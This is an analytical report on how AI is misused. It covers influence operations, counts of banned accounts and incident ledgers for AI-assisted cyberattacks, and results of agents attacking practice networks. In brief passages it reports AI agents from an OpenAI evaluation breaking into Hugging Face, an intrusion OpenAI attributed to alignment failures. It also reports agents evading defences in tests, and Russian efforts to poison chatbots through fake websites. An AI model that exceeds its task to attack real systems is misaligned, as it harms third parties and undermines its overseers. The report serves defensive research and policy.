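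Dark Clark's public face was a research centre that employed people in Latin America. They seem to have worked in good faith, unaware that their employers were Russian, and apparently produced much of what the centre published themselves. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that the operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. A few forgeries that a newspaper or politician believes may matter more than thousands of posts, so the small amount of AI content does not prove that AI contributed little.

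AI played a more central role in "Bogus Bylines", an Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed on the same day. The operators placed almost 100 articles under the names of invented journalists. Editors at existing publications accepted the articles, which let the operators reach those publications' audiences. Langmoen's *How Iranian Operatives Used AI To Publish Fake Stories In US Media* examines one of the personas.

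| Operation | Rating | Main work of the models | Main route to an audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan posts (GTG-54004) | One | Writing posts | Fake accounts on one platform |
| French agency (GTG-54002) | Two | Writing and rewriting articles | New websites and fake accounts |
| International Burke Institute | Low Three | Writing promotional posts | New social media accounts and Telegram channels |
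| Fish Food | High Three | Writing and translating posts | Accounts with many followers |
| No Bell | Low Four | Writing articles and posts | African news sites |
| Bangui radio (GTG-04001) | Four | Writing scripts and doing office work | A radio station |
| Dark Clark | Five | Writing internal reports | A front organisation with local staff |

In these seven cases, the rating depends much more on how the operators reached an audience than on how much text a model wrote. This pattern is suggestive at best, because the companies chose which cases to publish and the scale gives higher ratings for access to mainstream media.

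### DCWeekly before and after AI

None of these cases shows what the same operation would have achieved without AI. The Russian-linked site DCWeekly comes closer, because researchers could identify the date its operators switched to AI. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) used the switch as a natural experiment, a comparison set up by events rather than by researchers.

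DCWeekly posed as an American news site. Until September 2023 its operators copied articles almost word for word from other outlets, mostly the far-right site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT. On 20 September the wording became original, but the facts, quotations and pictures still came from other sites. One article included a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Wack and colleagues collected nearly everything on the site and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023, before the BBC exposed the operation.

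After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Output had fallen in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the busier period before that fall as their baseline to avoid exaggerating the effect. They could not rule out other changes at the same time, such as new staff or a larger budget.

The increase is notable because copying already takes little effort. Leaked notes show that AI also helped select articles by scoring their importance, with reasons. An operator who has a model choose and rewrite articles can run more of the process unattended than one who pastes them in by hand.

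To measure breadth, the researchers had software sort the words in the articles into 28 topics and estimate each article's mix. They then calculated the entropy of the mix:

*H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of topic *i* in an article. Entropy is zero when an article has a single topic and rises as the mix becomes more even. Average entropy rose from 0.29 before the switch to 0.45 after it, and it increased for every number of topics the researchers tried.

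This is weaker evidence than it seems that the site covered a broader range of topics, because averaging the articles' scores measures how mixed the topics were within each article. A site could cover 28 topics in 28 single-topic articles and still score zero. The change in sources is more convincing evidence. Before the switch, the operators took articles from outlets that already had the slant they wanted. Afterwards, they drew on Fox News and Russian state media, and used the model to translate the articles and adjust their tone. Coverage of guns and crime also increased, even after the researchers allowed for the wars in Ukraine and Israel, but this may reflect what the new sources covered.

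Wack and colleagues tested persuasion with ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period, which they showed to American adults. Their analysis included 880 participants. Reading an article from either period substantially increased agreement with its main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the site about equally credible in both periods.

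The operators published more without a detectable loss of persuasiveness. The survey compared articles they produced with AI to articles they had copied from established partisan outlets, a fairly high standard for a 2023 model. But survey participants were given the articles to read, and the operators' harder problem was getting anyone to open them. A null result in a sample of this size also does not rule out a small difference in either direction.

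Some of DCWeekly's stories reached a large audience. A false claim that the Ukrainian president had bought luxury yachts spread to tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress. According to Wack and colleagues, the operators had carefully crafted such stories, and the many rewritten news articles probably made the site look real. The number of people who read the rewritten articles would therefore be a poor measure of how well they served that purpose.

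### Does low reach mean that AI adds little?

In late 2025, *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a study for the analysis company Graphika, reported that AI had made influence campaigns faster and larger. Researchers had also expected it to make them more sophisticated. According to NBC News' summary of the study, *Large online propaganda campaigns are flooding the internet with 'AI slop'* (2025), the nine operations it covered had all increasingly adopted generative AI, and many used it badly.

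One reading is that AI contributes little, because producing text never limited these operations. Russia's trolls and hackers reached Category Six in 2016 without generative AI. Spamouflage had hardly any real audience in 2019, and the similar Chinese campaign against Takaichi had hardly any in 2025, as the argument about scarce attention would predict. DCWeekly also fits this reading. In eight months it published more than twice as many articles as Anthropic counted on all 70 GTG-54002 sites, and much of that output predated its use of AI.

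The other explanation is that providers and platforms stop operations before they find an audience. That is plausible for some of the cases Anthropic describes, and removals by platforms clearly limited the campaign against Takaichi. It is less plausible for programmes that have run for years, such as that of the Chinese teams, who had harassed dissidents since at least 2023 and still reported tiny audiences for most of their posts.

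Audience figures would not capture some effects, such as influence on chatbots. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) reports on a Bloomberg investigation of 73 internal documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. The documents describe plans to use imitation encyclopaedias, news sites and think tanks to shape search results and chatbots' answers. The plans included about 200,000 web pages for Germany. The company had set up at least three of the encyclopaedias before a hosting firm blocked them.

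A website can affect a chatbot's answers even if nobody visits it, so a lack of readers does not make it harmless. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) audited ten leading AI tools for *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* and found that they repeated false claims from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network 33 per cent of the time. The figure does not measure how often ordinary users ask about those claims or believe the answers, and newer models may behave differently.

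The providers' cases also leave out operators who use only open-weight models and careful ones who haven't been caught, and these may be more successful than the operators in the published cases. But Anthropic says it published its most notable cases, so a provider that had found an AI-written campaign with a huge audience would probably have reported it.

The evidence better supports the first reading for mass posting to the general public. AI saves operators a lot of work, but the operations with the most reach depended on a radio station, established accounts, existing news outlets or local staff. The second reading is stronger for harassment and personal deception, where the target can be a single dissident and the operator may lack only the ability to write fluent Persian or imitate a friend, which a model can provide.

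## Counts of incidents and banned accounts

Companies choose which cases they publish, so those cases cannot show how common malicious AI workflows are or how quickly they are spreading. Counts are better for this if the people counting apply the same rule throughout and know the total number of attacks. The main counts published by late 2026 all fail at least one of these conditions, but they provide information about ordinary attackers that case reports leave out.

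### What 832 banned accounts did

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned other accounts in the same period, but the researchers included only those whose activity they knew in enough detail to match with techniques in MITRE ATT&CK. They summarised what each account did and extracted the techniques from the summaries, which gave them 13,873 observed actions.

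Most of these users wanted help preparing an attack. The most common activity, seen in 574 accounts (69 per cent), was developing capabilities, which nearly always meant writing malware. Only 54 accounts (6.5 per cent) used Claude for lateral movement, which made up less than 1 per cent of the observed actions.

The technique counts include both users who had Claude write code for a technique and users who had Claude carry it out, according to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which used 793 accounts from the same research. For example, more than half of the 832 accounts appear under "data from local system", but many of those users may only have written malware that could collect such data.

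The researchers also scored each account for risk. About 33 per cent of the accounts scored medium or above in the first six months, and 56 per cent in the second.

Nearly all of that growth was probably in the medium band. According to Verizon, fewer than 1 per cent of its 793 accounts (seven at most) were high or critical risk. Verizon describes the ratings slightly differently, so Anthropic may have changed its method between the two publications.

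The attackers' requests changed much less than their risk scores. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves of the year. Account discovery, or finding out which user accounts a compromised system has, rose by 8.9 per cent, and phishing fell by 8.6 per cent. These shifts suggest more work inside victims' networks, but they are small compared with the rise of 23 percentage points in the share of accounts at medium risk or above. If many accounts scored just below the threshold in the first half, an increase of only a few points in their scores could have moved many of them above it. Guru and colleagues also acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

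### A score that adds instead of multiplying

Anthropic's risk score has three parts:

*risk score = threat (0 to 35) + vulnerability (0 to 35) + impact (0 to 30)*

Guru and colleagues use "threat" to cover the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, along with outside intelligence about the user. Their "vulnerability" score measures how much the model could contribute to the harm, with extra points for interfaces that can automate actions, such as Claude Code. They use "impact" to cover actual and potential consequences.

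Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any one of them makes the whole risk zero. Anthropic chose addition because it wants to notice an account even when one factor is missing or unclear. For example, if someone with obvious criminal intent gets Claude to write working malware but nobody has found a victim, scores of 30, 30 and 0 would add up to 60, while multiplying them would give 0.

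A summed score is a reasonable way to decide which accounts to investigate, but it does not estimate expected harm. An account that scores 60 is not necessarily twice as dangerous as one that scores 30, so the rise in risk scores between the two halves of the year does not measure how much more damage attackers did.

GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage campaign of September 2025, received the maximum risk score of 100. It used 30 techniques, which is above the median, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many and several low-risk accounts used more. The formula for the score does not include the number of techniques. Someone who asks for 30 pieces of code has the same technique count as someone whose agent carries out 30 techniques in a live network, although the second has got much further with an attack.

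Guru and colleagues attribute GTG-1002's high score to its orchestration, in which agents connected many stages of the attack and made decisions along the way. The formula has no separate term for orchestration, so it must have raised the score through other parts, such as the model's contribution or the impact. Eighty per cent of the accounts in the study misused Claude Code, so that alone did not distinguish the group.

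The study also found that skill was a poor guide to risk. An account's technical sophistication had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of its score, so skill accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) adds that the least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20. This fits the claim that AI lets less skilled people do more. But Claude graded users' skill from their prompts and use of tools, and errors in those grades would make the correlation look weaker than it is.

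### A public ledger of 289 attacks

Daniel Miessler, who writes a newsletter on security and AI, has compiled a public list of cyberattacks in which attackers used or probably used AI. On 17 November 2026, his *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) contained 289 incidents since January 2023. AI ran the attack on its own in 25 of them, worked semi-autonomously in 67 and assisted a person in the other 197.

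| | 2025 | 2026, to 17 November |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 80 | 177 |
| Average per month | About 7 | About 17 |
| AI did some of the attack itself | 13 (16%) | 79 (45%) |
| AI only assisted a person | 67 (84%) | 98 (55%) |

Miessler grades the evidence that attackers used AI:

- Confirmed (146 incidents): the AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attackers used AI, and has evidence such as the provider's records or recovered prompts.
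- Strong (110): a credible security company or agency infers AI use from traces, such as comments in the code.
- Suspected (33): AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin or second-hand, or comes from the attacker's own claims.

These grades apply only to the use of AI. A "confirmed" incident may have done little damage, and the AI's role in it may have been minor.

An incident can also count as "confirmed" when no second party has checked the claim. Only 57 incidents had two or more independent publishers, so at least 89 of the 146 confirmed ones did not. This weakness is predictable, because the provider is often the only organisation that has the attacker's conversations.

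The ledger covers more than malicious workflows. All five of its incidents from 2023 involve faked voices or faces, such as a cloned voice in a fake kidnapping. The number of incidents it lists for each month also depends on when companies publish reports. All five entries for February 2024 concern ChatGPT users, and OpenAI began publicly reporting misuse that month.

Miessler (2026) wrote in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* that he had built the site over the previous few weeks, so he had to fill in the earlier years afterwards, when some old reports would have been harder to find. Investigators in 2023 were also less likely to look for AI.

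Larger incident databases rely partly on AI to sort their entries, which can introduce other errors. MIT uses a language model to classify reports that people voluntarily submit to the AI Incident Database, and advises users to treat any trends as indicative. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes AI-generated summaries of news stories. Its summary *Google Thwarts First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit Attempt* (2026) describes criminals trying to have AI find and weaponise a flaw "autonomously", but Google had said only that a model probably helped with both. Another, *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), is about the DeepSeek user whose autonomous attacks failed, so anyone counting headlines would wrongly record a successful autonomous attack.

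### Out of how many?

Neither the banned accounts nor the ledger can show what proportion of attacks involve AI, because that requires a total number of attacks. Verizon's report has one of the largest totals available, covering more than 31,000 security incidents in 145 countries from November 2024 to October 2025, including over 22,000 confirmed data breaches. The data come from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces and cyber insurance brokers.

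Verizon did not sort those breaches by whether the attackers used AI. Its figures on AI come from Anthropic's 793 accounts. It cannot match those accounts with the breaches, so dividing one number by the other would be meaningless.

Phishing made up 44 per cent of the techniques for breaking in that the banned users sought help with. In Verizon's breach data, however, its share was 16 per cent, the same as the year before. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing against organisations more successful. That is a reasonable reading, but phishing's share can stay constant while the number of attacks grows, if other kinds of breach are growing too.

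Verizon also checked how unusual the AI-assisted techniques were by counting the known malicious programs and hacking tools that already used each one. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5 per cent of the observations involved a technique with at most one known example. This supports the view that attackers mostly used AI for familiar work. But the accounts date from before March 2026, so they don't cover attackers' use of the much stronger models released since.

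One figure from the report has been misreported as a measure of AI attacks. Attackers got in through software flaws in 31 per cent of the breaches, whether or not they used AI. Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), said these breaches started that way "in an AI world". Three days later, *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), from Thailand's national cybersecurity response team, ThaiCERT, reported in its headline AI-assisted exploitation and attacks "in 31% of Recent Data Breaches".

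The latest edition of IBM's annual study has a smaller total, covering 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, according to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*. The study could in principle estimate how many breaches involved AI, but only among organisations that had a breach and could tell whether AI was involved. The largest breach it covered involved 115,380 records, so it would miss thefts as large as several in Anthropic's case reports.

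### The 80 per cent that MIT withdrew

In April 2025, researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and the security company Safe Security published a working paper, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race: When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025). They collected records of 2,811 ransomware attacks from 2023 and 2024 and linked 2,272 of them, or 80.83 per cent, to groups that they said used AI.

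The paper's figure of 2,272 AI-driven attacks is the total for the eight groups it lists, from LockBit with 815 attacks to Funksec with 74. The paper counts all of a group's attacks as AI-driven if the group used AI for anything, so the figure does not show how many of the attacks involved AI.

The evidence about the groups was weak too. For four of them, including the two largest, the paper's list cites advisories from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* (Gooding, 2025) notes that none of the CISA advisories mention AI. Without those four groups, the share falls to 20 per cent. The paper also gives WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of AI-powered attacks, although both were 2017 outbreaks of conventional malware.

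Criticism of the paper spread in late October 2025. In TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, Kevin Beaumont, who also criticised Anthropic's report on GTG-1002, dismissed the findings as almost complete nonsense. MIT had taken the paper offline by 31 October. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* reported that a revised version was being prepared.

The withdrawal shows that a count of attackers cannot replace a count of attacks. It does not show that ransomware groups rarely use AI. The difference between the two counts matters for other figures too. According to the OECD's *AI-Enabled Cyberattacks Surge, Slashing Breakout Times to Under 30 Minutes* (2026), a report by the security company CrowdStrike found an 89 per cent rise in AI-enabled attacks. To interpret that number, a reader needs to know whether it covers only attacks in which someone found evidence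 of AI use, or every attack by groups known to use AI.

### Several "first" autonomous attacks

Companies have announced the first AI attack several times since 2025, and most of the announcements can be true because the companies define an AI attack differently.

| Announcement | What was new | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptLock, August 2025 | Ransomware that has a model write its code | University researchers built and tested it | No real victims |
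| GTG-1002, November 2025 | An attack on many targets, mostly without human intervention | Chose targets and approved major steps | A handful of break-ins |
| Criminals' zero-day, May 2026 | A zero-day exploit that criminals developed with AI | Planned a mass attack | No known victims |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | An intrusion driven entirely by AI agents | Ran a test, without ordering the attack | Break-in at a real company |
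| exploit_agent, November 2026 | Patches turned into exploits and attacks with no human in the loop | Set up the system | Data from real victims on the server |

Anthropic reported what it called the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale", and the AI Incident Database reproduces that wording. Because of "largely" and "at scale", a smaller attack with less human help could have come earlier without contradicting Anthropic, and Google could still announce a fully automated attack a year later.

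ESET used a very different standard for PromptLock. After the malware turned out to be an academic prototype, ESET still called its samples the first known case of AI-powered ransomware, according to Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project*. The claim is defensible if "case" means a program, but most readers would probably take it to mean an attack.

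The intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, meets a strict definition of autonomy and is good evidence of what agents can do, but it doesn't belong in a count of malicious workflows because no criminal was behind it. The CyberSec Guru's *OpenAI’s AI Accidentally Hacked Hugging Face During Cybersecurity Testing* reports that Hugging Face called it the first incident it had seen that appeared to be driven entirely by AI agents. OpenAI then disclosed that the agents came from one of its own evaluations. It later blamed failures of alignment and security, according to Otto's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026).

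The counts also depend on definitions. Google announced exploit_agent as the first of its kind on 16 November 2026. A day later, Miessler's ledger listed 25 incidents in which AI ran on its own. Unless Google missed the earlier incidents, the ledger uses a looser definition, so its total should not be used as a count of fully automated attacks in Google's sense.

### Why a count can rise

The number of published incidents depends on more than the number of attacks:

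*published incidents = attacks with AI × chance that someone notices the AI × chance that someone publishes the case*

Suppose attackers used AI in 2,000 attacks in each of two years. In the first year, investigators notice the AI in 10 per cent of the attacks and publish 40 per cent of those cases, which gives 80 incidents. In the second, they notice it in 20 per cent and publish half of those cases, which gives 200. These counts roughly match the ledger's total for 2025 and its annual rate for 2026, even though the number of attacks stayed the same.

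Both chances have probably increased. Anthropic has expanded its automated detection to cover the behaviour it saw in high-risk accounts, and investigators have learned to look for agents' working files and for comments typical of AI-written code. Publicity has also grown. The AI Incident Database lists many news stories about GTG-1002 alone, including one in the *New York Times*. A security company that finds signs of AI in a routine break-in now has a good reason to write about it.

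Changes in selection can have the same effect. If Anthropic began keeping fuller records of accounts used inside networks, more of those accounts would qualify for a study like Guru and colleagues', and the average risk would rise. A provider that gains customers will ban more accounts even if the proportion of criminals stays the same. As AI becomes a normal part of programming, almost every attack will involve some AI. The count of attacks "with AI" will then approach the count of all attacks, whether or not the AI makes much difference.

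Even so, autonomous attacks probably did increase in 2026. In the ledger, incidents in which AI did some of the attack itself rose from 13 to 79, while those in which it only assisted a person rose from 67 to 98. Better detection of AI should have raised both. More autonomous attacks get more publicity, which could explain some of the difference, but several companies separately found agents on attackers' servers that year. The increase is therefore fairly clear, but sixfold is a poor estimate of the rate of growth.

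A better estimate would come from taking random samples of break-ins from both years and having the same investigators check them for signs of AI use in the same way.

### Why ordinary misuse looks milder

Only 6.5 per cent of the banned accounts used Claude for lateral movement, as GTG-1002 did. Anthropic's case reports may make such use seem more common, mainly because they describe the company's most notable cases, while the study of 832 accounts includes hundreds of people who wanted help with a piece of malware. Even the study probably makes typical misuse look more serious than it is, because it left out accounts with too little activity to analyse.

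Other features of the account data make attackers look less dangerous than they are. Anthropic bans many users before they finish an attack, so some who would have moved through a network were stopped first. Others may have taken code from Claude and done the rest of the attack by hand or with another company's model.

One operation can also use several accounts. The Korean-language users that OpenAI banned in 2025, for example, each seemed to have a separate job. Viewed separately, the accounts of such a team look like several people with narrow interests, and an investigator can see the full campaign only by linking them.

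The typical account is a poor guide to total harm, because a few attackers can do most of the damage. The ShinyHunters affiliate who broke into one software supplier in 2026 took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Hundreds of banned users who never got beyond writing malware may have done less harm combined.

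## Tests of AI agents on practice networks and simulated social media

The outcome of a real attack depends on the attacker's skill and the victim's weaknesses as well as the model, and an attack may fail because the provider banned the account partway through. Testers can remove much of this uncertainty about the model's contribution by giving an agent a fixed target and a goal, usually with the provider's safeguards off, and repeating the attempt several times. The results are good evidence of what a model can do when someone directs it at a target, but they don't show how often people will use models this way.

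### Four kinds of test

| Test | The agent's task | What success shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle | Find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a small, self-contained system | The model has a particular skill | Whether it can combine that skill with others |
| Known flaw | Turn a documented flaw in real software into a working exploit | The model can do what attackers do after a vendor discloses a flaw | Whether it could have found the flaw, or reached a machine that has it |
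| Practice network, or "cyber range" | Carry out many steps across several simulated machines | The model can keep a long attack going | Whether defenders would have stopped it |
| Live network, with permission | Find weaknesses in an organisation's real systems | The model can cope with systems that nobody built for a test | Whether it would succeed if the owner were trying to keep it out |

Scores on these tests are not comparable. On a set of puzzles, 60 per cent usually means the agent solved 60 per cent of them. Tests on known flaws often give marks for partial progress, so an agent can score 30 per cent without producing a working exploit. On a practice network, completing an average of 60 per cent of the steps could mean every attempt stalled at the same point, or that some attempts finished and others failed early. Tests on live networks can't be scored as a percentage, because nobody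 knows how many weaknesses there are to find.

### Puzzles and known flaws

Capture-the-flag challenges are security puzzles named after the hidden text, or "flag", that a solver must find. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a set of 96 narrow cyber tasks. The easiest suit a technically minded beginner, and the hardest need over ten years of experience. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, but a year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 per cent of the time.

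AISI also measures how long the tasks would take a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of task the best models could complete at this success rate had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend by a wide margin. On every attempt, Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks that take experts eight hours or more, so AISI could no longer determine how long a task must be before the model starts to fail.

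Other testers have the same problem. OpenAI retired its own puzzles and one of its tests on known flaws because recent models solve nearly all of them, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model in September. Findings about what models can't do have also become outdated quickly. In February 2026, Liu and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory reported that models consistently failed puzzles that required long planning or complex reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Seven months later, GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2 per cent of 262 reverse-engineering tasks within four tries. The tasks came from only 19 programs, which limits their variety, but the programs were private, so the model is unlikely to have seen them in training.

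Tests on known flaws are closer to real attacks, but the answers may be in the models' training data. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The agent receives a description of each flaw and the patch that fixed it. It earns marks for up to 16 milestones, and full marks if it can run any code it chooses. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent, counting its best results over five attempts at each flaw.

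OpenAI thinks Astra's 100 per cent score may be inflated. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded with a different published flaw that it recalled. The company therefore built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on this version than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws, so memory alone does not explain the improvement.

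### The Last Ones

AISI's main practice network, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The complete attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. The agent begins with access to the network. There are no defenders, and the agent is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, summarised the early results in March 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that, in eighteen months, the best public models had gone from making almost no progress in an attack on a simulated company network to completing more than half of it. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model eighteen months earlier. A full attempt cost about £65, and no public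 model had finished the attack.

That last finding was out of date within weeks, because in April Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack. The table gives the results AISI published for 2026 models, some jointly with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Every attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes.

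| Model | Published | Average steps, of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | – | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | – | 6 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 11 | None |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Leading closed American models | July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

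With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The difference between 3 and 6 successes could therefore be luck, and the difference between 6 and 7 is not meaningful. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the change from no model completing the attack to several models completing it repeatedly.

The attempts also varied more than the averages show. In April, Mythos Preview completed 220 steps across ten attempts, and 96 of those came from its three complete attacks. The other seven attempts reached step 18 on average. The model could evidently finish but often got stuck, as one would expect in a long chain of steps where each can fail.

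AISI has a second range, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but it got stuck on the ordinary office systems rather than the industrial ones. The later version of the same model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. That version came from further training rather than a new release, so a model may already be more capable than the results published under its name suggest.

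AISI found that agents were still making progress when they reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and expects they would get further with more. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, such a run costs roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. That is close to the NCSC's £65, so both figures probably describe the same kind of attempt. An attacker who could afford to hire a skilled human for a day could afford many such runs, so results from the ranges may underestimate what a determined user could achieve with these models.

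As of late October, AISI's list of posts included no newer range results. The closest alternative results for the strongest models of autumn 2026 come from Irregular, a company that tests models for their developers. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in 59 per cent of its attempts at ten long, multi-stage attack scenarios, compared with 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once.

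### Kimi K3 and the open-weight models

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matters because the company planned to release it as an open-weight model, which people could use without being monitored or banned. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared in July, a week after the company released the model and shortly before the weights were due to be available for download.

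The clearest gap was in writing exploits. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never reached the final milestone, running code of its choice, on any of the 41 flaws. The leading closed models reached it on an average of 20. Kimi K3 still scored 32 per cent overall because it earned marks for earlier milestones, so the overall score alone does not show whether a model completed any exploits.

The gap was smaller on The Last Ones, where Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and finished once. A model can apparently take over a small, badly protected network without being able to write a first-rate browser exploit. This fits the evidence from real break-ins, in which attackers mostly used stolen passwords and familiar weaknesses. The range result is probably more relevant than the browser exploit result for victims with poor security.

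Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had turned off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, so the results compare what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get from them. A criminal might get more attack work out of Kimi K3 than out of a stronger model that refuses.

The time defenders have before such abilities become freely available depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. AISI's July analysis, finished before it tested Kimi K3, estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Kimi K3 roughly fits that estimate, since it did about as well on the range as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out five months earlier, in February. But its one complete attack came only three months after the first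 by any model.

Price differences are larger still. AISI estimated that a full-length range run cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. About 70 DeepSeek runs would therefore cost as much as one Opus run. But DeepSeek got less far on the range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not among the best models at hacking even then, so the extra attempts might add little.

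### AgentCyberRange

Testing agents on a practice network with one intended route may overstate the ability of those that happen to be good at that route. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), at Fudan University in Shanghai, tried to correct for this in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*. They built eight company-like networks with 156 internal machines, some of which had no weakness to find, and added a separate set of 110 flaws in 15 real web applications. Some networks had antivirus-style defences or decoy machines designed to expose intruders. The test is public, so other researchers can repeat it.

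Six AI systems took part. The best was GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool:

| Task | With little information | With specific hints |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws in web applications | 16.1% | 33.0% |
| Spreading through a network after gaining a foothold | 31.7% | 46.3% |

The hints, such as which pages of a website contained flaws, doubled the success rate on web applications. This suggests that agents often failed because they did not find the flaws. But that was only part of the difficulty, since even with hints the best system failed at two-thirds of the web tasks.

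GPT-5.5 completed AISI's entire range in 3 of 10 attempts, which seems hard to reconcile with its 32 per cent success rate on smaller tasks in another test. The two tests used different scaffolds, budgets and networks, and AISI's network had no defences or decoys. I expect results from one network to carry over poorly to another, and these two tests are evidence of this.

The Fudan researchers ran every system three times and got unstable results. Agents missed hidden parts of the websites, lost track during multi-step attacks, triggered the decoys and left warning signs for defenders. Unexpectedly, they also found flaws nobody had planted, including a zero-day in a popular image-generation program, and sometimes altered their attack code until it got past a machine's defences. The unreliability would matter more to an attacker who needs to break into a particular organisation than to one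 who can choose among many victims.

### Real software and real networks

In Irregular's hardest tests, the targets are current commercial software and devices, with no planted flaw and no intended route. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 such challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The gains were uneven:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
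| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular grouped the challenges by how difficult it expected them to be, with only seven in the elite group. Both models did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so human predictions of what an AI will find difficult are evidently rough.

Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, meaning one with all its normal protections in place, but OpenAI's own staff did. They had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, and supervised it for safety without giving it any ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the staff then found that this version lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It broke into the operating system in less than 12 hours.

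The difference may be due to resources. OpenAI gave Astra up to 64 subagents, web access and the targets' source code, while Irregular worked without access to the public internet. If resources do explain the difference, a test that gives a model little time and few subagents will underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do with it.

None of these tests includes a human for comparison, but a Stanford-led study from December 2025 does, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. With permission, ten professional testers and several AI agents looked for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines. The team's own scaffold, ARTEMIS, which divides the work among subagents, came second overall. It found nine valid weaknesses, and 82 per cent of its submissions were correct. Existing scaffolds did worse than most of the professionals.

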